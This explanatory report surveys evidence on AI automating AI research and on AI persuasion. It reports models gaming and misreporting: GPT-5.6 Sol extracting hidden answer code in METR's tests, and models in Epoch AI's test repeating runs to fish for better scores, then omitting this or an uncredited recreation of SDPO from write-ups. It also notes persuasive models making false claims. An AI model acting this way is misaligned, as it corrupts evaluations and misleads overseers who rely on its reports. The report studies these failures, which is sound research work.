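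With more time, an agent can come close to the best human teams on a problem like this. *A-Evolve-Training*, by Shi, He and colleagues, describes a system that refined a 30-billion-weight model over several weeks without human help. It scored 0.86 in a public contest, against 0.87 for the top human entry, and came eighth out of roughly 4,000. A-EVO Lab acknowledges in *Autonomous research at frontier scale* that this was one contest with one model. The system can also run on much larger models, but the lab has no human results to compare it with at that size.

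A method that scores well in a test is useful to a company only if it also works outside the test. Anthropic had AI agents study how to train a strong model from a weaker model's answers, as a stand-in for how people could supervise AI more capable than themselves. According to the AI news site tokenfeed, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed a human team and came close to a perfect score in five days, for $18,000. The larger of the two models they trained had only about 4 billion weights, and each training run took less than two hours. When Anthropic tried the winning method on a production model, it found no statistically significant improvement.

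A later Anthropic study, from August 2026, had a better result. AI agents looked for training methods to reduce common failures such as deception and flattery. Their best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. That is encouraging, though leading models are far more than 4.5 times as large as those in most experiments.

### Task horizons

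METR's task horizon compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to each model's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The usual figure, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, reports that this length rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, about 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

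In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. If METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, as it usually does, the horizon is 11.3 hours. If it counts them as successes, the horizon is over 270 hours. If it excludes them, the horizon is 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400. METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

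Because the tests contain few long tasks, judgments about a small number of attempts can change the result more than twentyfold. METR (2026) noted in a progress report that most of the tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less. A horizon of several days therefore depends on extrapolating well past most of the data. METR is also short of staff time and warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip some releases.

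METR still concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also places the model below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post, but reports that it did not change any conclusions as a result. In a November update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

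Even a reliable horizon of 12 hours would not mean that AI could replace a researcher for 12 hours, because real research is messier than METR's tasks. METR lists 16 features that make work messy, and its original tasks had fewer than four on average.

### Choosing experiments and predicting results

TasteVal tests one part of research taste, namely how well an AI chooses experiments and learns from them when given a problem. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new problems on subjects such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI being tested describes each experiment in words, and a separate model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the score. Each test run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

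For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts worked with the same coding model under the same limits, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

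The main measure compares the chip time that the AI and an expert need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the AI needs 20, the AI has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, equivalent to needing about 17 hours to match 40 hours of an expert's experiments. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied greatly between problems. The model's runs cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

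Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. This matters for the growth models in which a shortage of chips for experiments could hold back an intelligence explosion, because a researcher who needs half the chip time benefits as much as one whose chips run twice as fast. But the quality of the final results is improving much more slowly. Relative to the experts' final scores, the models' scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

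The transcripts also showed a weakness in how Fable 5.1 ran experiments. It rarely repeated one, whereas the strongest human experts began by repeating the same experiment to measure how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 also tended to combine several training runs in one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

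Part of a researcher's judgment is predicting how an experiment will turn out before running it. Chan and colleagues report that AI can sometimes predict more accurately than people which research ideas will work, citing *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, a June 2025 paper by Wen, Si and colleagues. Wen and Si's team gave models and human experts pairs of ideas from published papers, such as two ways to get round a model's safeguards, and asked which had performed better. On pairs from language research, a version of GPT-4.1 with special training and access to other papers was right 64% of the time, while human experts were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. But the leading general-purpose models of the time also did no better than chance, and published papers leave out most ideas that failed completely.

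Jaffe and Sherburn ran a related test in which newer models had to predict the exact scores of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal. The simplest method is to predict that the next score will equal the last one, and random variation between runs limits how accurate any method can be. The models have closed about half the gap between the simplest method's accuracy and that limit. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it by October 2030. Because prediction is improving gradually, it probably doesn't explain much of the rapid rise in the multiplier.

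### Open-ended research

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) describes Sakana AI's AI Scientist, a system designed to automate nearly the whole research process. It generates research ideas, writes and runs the experiments, and writes up the results. To find experiments that work, it tries several versions and continues only from the promising ones. Kirgis and colleagues report that its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a 2025 machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed in advance.

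This shows that the steps can fit together without a person, but acceptance at a workshop is weak evidence of good research. Workshops generally have lower standards than the main conference, and even main conferences judge papers inconsistently. When NeurIPS, a leading conference, had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. AI can also generate papers cheaply, so a developer can submit many. If each had an independent 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. Sakana AI disclosed all three of its submissions, which makes its result easier to interpret, but one acceptance out of three is still very little evidence.

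*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that compared AI agents with a specific human discovery. The agents had to invent a new method for refining a language model after its main training. The target was the improvement from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

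On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but this fell to 15% after accounting for how much its method slowed training. It also seems to have copied older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Fable 5 barely mentioned these repeats in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol omitted them. Researchers had to check all the work before they could tell that the models had found almost nothing.

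While Epoch AI was finishing the study, newer models came out that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly recreating SDPO, which it didn't mention in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several poor results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of these attempts matched the original result. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

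*ResearchGym* (2026) uses a similar design with several published papers, keeping their data and scoring code but withholding the central method. Kirgis and colleagues removed the automatic score. They took the main research questions from two unpublished, human-written NeurIPS submissions, one about the structure of the "personas" that language models adopt and the other about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model and a smaller budget for chips. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

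They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. But the agents had done all of the engineering, including repairing faulty computing set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. Before the test, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' initial hypotheses also resembled those of the original authors.

The agents did much worse at testing the hypotheses. The personas agent planned to explore three methods for 36 to 48 hours, but stopped after five hours, once the first method had shown some basic positive results. The other agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no internal signal would. One reviewer called this "proof by example". When AI reviewers objected to the design of the studies, the agents added caveats instead of changing the design. Both finished with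 more than half of their budget for the model unspent.

The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own ways to answer the research questions, so they may have been harsher than usual. Bias probably doesn't explain everything, because the agents' self-reviews also recommended rejecting every draft. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures. Two research questions are still a small sample, and other kinds of AI research may need less creativity.

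### Why the results differ

These studies differ in several ways at once, as the table shows.

| | TasteVal | Epoch AI's test | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the question | Testers | Testers | Authors of the unpublished papers |
| Who wrote the code | A separate coding model | The AI under test | The AI under test |
| Automatic score | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human comparison | Best of at least two experts, with the same limits | A successful published method | The standard of a leading conference |
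| Best result without knowing the answer | 2.3 times as efficient as the experts | 15% of the human gain | Two rejections |

The difference is partly due to the age of the models. Opus 4.8, which produced the two rejected papers, had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, slightly below the human baseline. The newer Opus 5.5 might have done better on the open-ended questions too.

The separate coding model seems to matter less. When Opus 4.8 did its own coding on TasteVal, its multiplier was 0.80, statistically indistinguishable from 0.84. Coding was not the main problem for Kirgis and colleagues' agents either. Coding may have mattered more in Epoch AI's test, where Fable 5 couldn't reproduce SDPO's results even when given the paper. A coding error in a new training method can look like a bad idea, because both produce a disappointing score.

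Models seem to do better when they have an automatic score. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four of their problems, so the models had to work out their own ways to measure progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to about 0.06. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant, and the human experts never attempted the version with hidden scoring. But the direction of the change fits the results of Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents had to decide for themselves whether their evidence was good enough.

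A score doesn't help an AI much if it needs an idea it doesn't already know. Jaffe and Sherburn sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Most weak submissions adjusted a standard recipe, while most of the stronger ones combined published techniques. None of the 540 contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. TasteVal's problems had no published solutions, but a good combination of known methods was enough to beat the experts. Epoch AI's test required something closer to a new method, and its results from GPT-6 Astra show how easily something a model remembers can be mistaken for something it invented.

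However, the human experts invented nothing in TasteVal either. Of their submissions, 20% adjusted a standard recipe, 72% combined known techniques, and 8% modified a known technique. So the absence of inventions is not evidence that AI is less inventive than people under the same conditions. Forty hours with one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

The human standard in the other two studies was much higher. The SDPO method worked well enough to publish, and many other researchers will have tried to improve training without finding anything as good. If Epoch AI had given 24 experts the same 3,000 hours of chip time, most might have failed too. Kirgis and colleagues compared six days of an agent's work with the results of a months-long effort. These are fair tests of whether AI can replace a successful research team, but they don't measure how AI compares with an ordinary researcher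 who has the same resources.

The differences in method don't excuse everything the agents did. In all three studies, models made mistakes that an ordinary researcher should know to avoid, such as trusting a small gain without repeating the experiment, or giving up on a broad idea after a few small tests. They seem to be much better at raising a score than at judging whether the score, or the experiment behind it, means what they think it does.

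Training on automatic scores may not fix this, and could make models less original. The conference digest describes researchers who trained a model to propose research ideas by rewarding those that worked. The number of ideas that were one of two stock solutions rose from 51 of 128 at the start to 119 of 128 after 68 rounds of training. Searching among many ideas without retraining the model worked better, and beat human experts on two training problems.

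### What the tests have not shown

Most of these tests start from a research question that somebody has already chosen. The AI Scientist proposes its own topics, but a workshop paper gives little indication of whether they were worth a laboratory's time. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that if models improve more slowly at choosing problems than at choosing experiments, the trend in TasteVal will overstate progress in research taste. Testing how well models choose problems would be slow, because the value of a research direction may not be clear for years.

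The experiments are also small. TasteVal uses one chip, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, whereas a leading company has to decide which ideas will still work in a training run on many thousands of chips. Anthropic's failure to carry over the weak-to-strong method is one of the few direct checks on whether ideas that work in small experiments also work at larger scale, and it involved an older model. None of the tests had an AI run a research programme for several months with other researchers depending on its results.

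The tests also haven't shown that a company could trust the AI's reports without checking them. Jaffe and Sherburn's auditing found no cheating in the final submissions of the current leading models, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents quickly dropped attractive claims that their data didn't support. But in Epoch AI's test, both models inflated their results. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute the low rate of cheating they found partly to careful instructions and task design, so honesty may depend on conditions that are hard to maintain across a whole company. In that case, humans would still need to review the AI's work, even if it did everything else.

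The newest models have narrowed some of these gaps but probably not closed them. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Epoch AI studies AI but does not build it, so its tasks are only a rough guide to how these models would do at a leading laboratory.

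## Measurements of AI's contribution inside AI companies

AI companies can observe how much AI helps their own researchers build the next model, which controlled tests can't show. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish some of these observations. The published data cover real work at full scale, but the companies choose what to measure and what to release.

### What the companies count

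Anthropic's best-known figure is the share of its code that Claude writes, which the company reports rose from the low single digits in early 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The figure is the percentage of lines merged into Anthropic's shared production code that the company can trace to Claude. The true share is probably higher, because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and some of the remaining lines are generated automatically by ordinary programs. Anthropic's leaders have given figures of 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

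Reported shares of AI-written code are much lower outside the leading laboratories. Microsoft's chief executive gave a figure of about 30% in April 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and a study of public code found that AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions in the United States. These figures have different units and dates, so they are only roughly comparable.

Chan and colleagues report a stricter measure, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Work in which an engineer directs Claude step by step counts toward the 80% but not the 26%. The measure depends on how the company divides work into tasks and weights them, and it would also rise if staff supervised less. If that work had once taken 26% of researchers' time and now took none, Amdahl's law would make research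 only about 1.35 times as fast, before counting any help with the other 74%.

OpenAI measures how long its agents run, and in mid-August 2026 the total was 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of its research staff. Before June, the total had been less than the staff's working time. The August figure doesn't mean that each researcher gained the equivalent of three more colleagues, because an agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach adds to the total, and a faster model that did the same work in half the time would reduce it.

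OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. Code was the largest category in January. Technical help and the monitoring of experiments have grown a lot since, but high-level planning is still a tiny fraction. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Some of the most convincing evidence of AI's contribution comes from everyday changes that people are unlikely to have made to impress outsiders. Researchers post fewer requests for technical help to their colleagues, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions.

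Google gives less detail. In a statement that Chan and colleagues quote, it says its staff use AI to some degree in almost all coding, technical design and generation of research ideas. This could mean anything from asking occasional questions to delegating all of the work.

Anthropic has also tried to measure Claude's research judgment. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which had access to the outcome of the session, compared the answer with the researcher's choice. It rated the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Because Anthropic had picked moments when researchers went wrong, the improvement between models is more informative than the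 64% itself. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

### Share of the work and speed of the work

Suppose a research project takes 50 working days. The researcher spends 10 of them writing code, 20 waiting for experiments, and 20 planning, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. If AI writes 80% of the code, the researcher saves eight days but spends two checking it. The project now takes 44 days, so it finishes about 1.14 times as fast. If AI wrote all the code and checking still took two days, the project would take 42 days.

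AI's share of the code can also rise without saving any time. If the researcher writes the same 1,000 lines as before and has AI add 4,000 lines of charts and tools that nobody needs, AI has written 80% of the code, but the project finishes no sooner. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, includes a guess that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets people generate a lot of low-value code with little effort.

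Some of the extra work is useful. In an earlier Anthropic staff survey, 27% of the work people did with Claude was work they would not otherwise have done, such as building optional tools and exploring ideas that weren't worth the effort by hand. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. The company would probably never have assigned anyone to the job, however, so the estimate does not measure time saved.

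Faster coding also creates more work for reviewers. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and it now has Claude check every proposed change as well. When the company tested Claude's reviews on past code, it found that they would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its chatbot service, which is useful but not enough to make human review unnecessary.

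### Asking developers and timing them

Companies can also ask their staff how much AI helps. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

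The main reason to distrust such answers is an experiment that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they already worked on. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI, then compared how long the two groups of tasks took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR 2026), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

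The AI tools in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown is not a guide to current systems. The gap between people's beliefs and the measured times is still a reason for caution, although today's users have more practice.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits in 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

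METR considers these results unreliable, and probably too low, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Task times were also hard to measure because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran.

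METR then surveyed technical workers (METR, 2026). Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. They also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey respondents and trial participants did different work, so both results could be right. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group surveyed.

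### From lines of code to the pace of research

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree with the analysis, works out what it would imply for research. Suppose a researcher's output is

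*C*^β × *N*^(1 − β),

where *C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of everything else, and β is the share of time that researchers spent on code before AI. If *C* rises eightfold and *N* stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^β. Kwa sets β at 50%, which gives 2.8.

This is more than the doubling that Amdahl's law allows when half of the work is coding. The law assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work, so the amount of code could also only double under it. An eightfold rise in code therefore means either that researchers have found ways to use code in place of other work, or that much of the new code adds little.

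Kwa thinks AI may have made Anthropic's code wordier. In METR's first trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though the estimate is rough. If Anthropic's code has become wordier to the same degree, the real increase in its code output is about 4.4-fold. AI probably also helps less with the most important code. Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

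The company's overall research speeds up by less, because it also depends on computing power. Kwa cites AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. The table applies both formulas with computing power held fixed.

| Time spent on code before AI | Researcher output, if code rose 8-fold | Pace of research | Researcher output, if code rose 4.4-fold | Pace of research |
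|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The result depends heavily on β, and Kwa's 50% is only a rough median of what people thought reasonable. These figures also assume that AI helps only with code, which is too pessimistic. If AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as productive, Kwa's 2.8 would become 3.2.

People also disagree about how much gains in researchers' productivity speed up research. Greenblatt's formula implies that research would go twice as fast if researchers became 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about five times. It also quotes Anthropic's view that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one Anthropic had observed, or roughly 40-fold. Under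 Greenblatt's formula, a 40-fold gain would make research more than seven times as fast.

OpenAI has published one piece of evidence that chips are scarce. In August 2026 it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips allocated to that class of model for one kind of training fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments to run, as one would expect if chips limited them more than ideas or code did. OpenAI also reports that its researchers now run more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but its stock of chips has also grown a lot, so AI may not account for much of the increase.

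### Whether AI progress has sped up

If AI were making research much faster, algorithms should be improving faster than before. The available estimates can't show whether they are. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026. That averages about 2.5-fold a year, but a seven-year average would hide a recent speedup. The gap between the threefold and tenfold yearly estimates isn't evidence of a speedup either, because the tenfold figure also covers the later stages of training. Companies have also disclosed little about how much computing power they have used to train models since 2024, so outsiders struggle to tell how much of the models' improvement comes from better algorithms and how much from more chips.

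The clearest acceleration in capability indices came too early for AI's contribution to research to explain it. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's task horizons show a smaller acceleration that October. Coding agents barely existed then. Epoch AI points instead to the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to the trial-and-error training that produces them. A better method found by people can therefore nearly double the pace of progress.

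The best evidence of a more recent break is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data on model performance, computing power, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The earlier period already includes most of the gain from reasoning models, so this acceleration is in addition to that gain.

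METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it is very unsure of the split and thinks other factors also contributed in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause.

Other reasonable choices of analysis put the acceleration anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The index consists mostly of well-specified tasks, at which AI improves fastest.

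A rough calculation suggests how much AI would have to be helping to explain the rise in the index. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year and that training compute has grown four- to fivefold. If each doubling of either adds the same number of points to the index, algorithms supplied about 40% of past growth. For the index to rise 1.9 times as fast while training compute grew at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve about three times as fast as before. Using the estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, they would have to improve about 2.5 times as fast. Both figures are above the 1.8 that Kwa's method gives for the second quarter of 2026, even with code output taken at face value. AI may have become much more helpful by October, or part of the rise in the index may reflect something other than faster research.

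Revenue provides a crude check that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Combined growth can speed up even if no company grows faster, because OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so Anthropic makes up a rising share of the total.

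If METR is roughly right, the pace of AI progress at one leading company nearly doubled while people still chose the research directions and closely supervised most of the work. That would mean a substantial acceleration does not require human-level AI research. It could still be a one-time speedup rather than the start of a self-sustaining acceleration. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but most of the evidence for METR's conclusions is not public. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying the details could help competitors.

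It is also unclear which way a company's interests would bias its figures. A large speed-up attracts investors and staff, but it may also trigger safety commitments and calls for regulation. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version.

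## Experiments on persuasion, negotiation and running organisations

AI companies can measure AI's effect on research from their own records, but evidence about AI's political skills comes mostly from experiments. Most of these test persuasion, which is easy to measure. Researchers ask people how strongly they support a policy, often on a scale from 0 to 100. They randomly assign some people to a persuasive message or conversation and others to a neutral one, then ask everyone again and measure the effect as the difference between the two groups' answers.

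A five-point effect doesn't mean that 5% of people changed sides. Everyone might have moved from 30 to 35 and still opposed the policy.

### From single messages to conversations

Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, ran three experiments in late 2022 with 4,829 Americans. Some participants read a short message by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 in favour of a policy such as a smoking ban or a carbon tax, while a control group read about an unrelated topic such as the history of skiing. The AI messages raised support by about 2 to 4 points on a 101-point scale. Messages by ordinary people did about as well. They raised support for a smoking ban by 3.4 points, compared with 3.6 for the AI messages, and support for an assault weapons ban by 2.4 points, compared with 1.8.

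AI models are more persuasive in conversation than in written messages. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues. The study had 76,977 British participants, according to the preprint, and later appeared in *Science*. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

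Views of presidential candidates are harder to change. In a study that *Nature* published in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of the two main candidates, chosen at random. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that the American sample included more than 2,300 people, two months before the 2024 election. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale after about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured her. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, this was about four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

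Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports larger effects among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland before their 2025 elections. The largest effect was among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Some of the change in the American experiment lasted at least a month. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects may not carry over to real politics.

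Earlier research found language models no more persuasive than standard campaign methods, as *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) notes. The paper found that newer models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, by margins that varied between models.

### What makes a model persuasive

The British experiments suggest that persuasiveness is only loosely connected to a model's general ability, so AI may not become a powerful persuader at about the same time as it becomes a good researcher. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that ten times as much training compute adds 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect. Yet two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but refined differently after their main training, differed by 3.5 points.

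Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving a model personal information about its listener added only 0.4 points, less than many people had feared.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a separate model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the separate model chose the most promising. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model with 8 billion weights from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

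A model that small would be of little use as an AI researcher, so persuasion seems to require much less general ability. But the whole system was not small, because the separate model was a version of GPT-4o. The system also needed a large collection of conversations to learn from, as Kokotajlo had expected of such tools.

Greater persuasiveness came with somewhat lower accuracy. Across all the experiments, 81% of the models' claims were more accurate than not. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to concentrate on facts and 78% under other instructions. Falsehoods don't seem to explain the persuasion, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author on both the *Science* and *Nature* papers, told Scientific American that a model starts making up claims when it runs out of accurate evidence.

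Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. These errors might not matter much to a campaign that talks to each voter once, but a minister who relied on such a system for advice would eventually act on a false claim.

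### AI against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with much stronger human opponents than the volunteers in earlier experiments. Participants gave their view on one of ten British policy proposals, then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with a person or an AI, without being told which. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political.

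The human debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and had an incentive to try hard because the most persuasive could win £1,000. Many of them later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Human effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
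|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the experiments with online workers and debaters, no person's estimated effect was as large as the AI's. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of humans.

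The AI's main advantage was speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Claims seem to persuade people whether or not they are true, and participants were poor at telling which were false.

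The experiment's rules probably made the AI's lead somewhat larger than it would be elsewhere, because the debaters, unlike real campaigners, could not paste in prepared text or start typing before their partner had replied. But a campaigner can't hold thousands of conversations at once, so the limit on speed removes an advantage that AI would have in practice.

The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

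Whether this counts as superhuman persuasion depends on the standard. In text conversations with paid strangers, AI beat some of the best human persuaders researchers could recruit. At human speed it only tied with the debaters, so it did not show deeper insight into people than they did. Hackenburg and colleagues add that experienced politicians, negotiators or salespeople might do better, as might people the listener already knows and trusts. The result falls far short of Bostrom's social-manipulation superpower.

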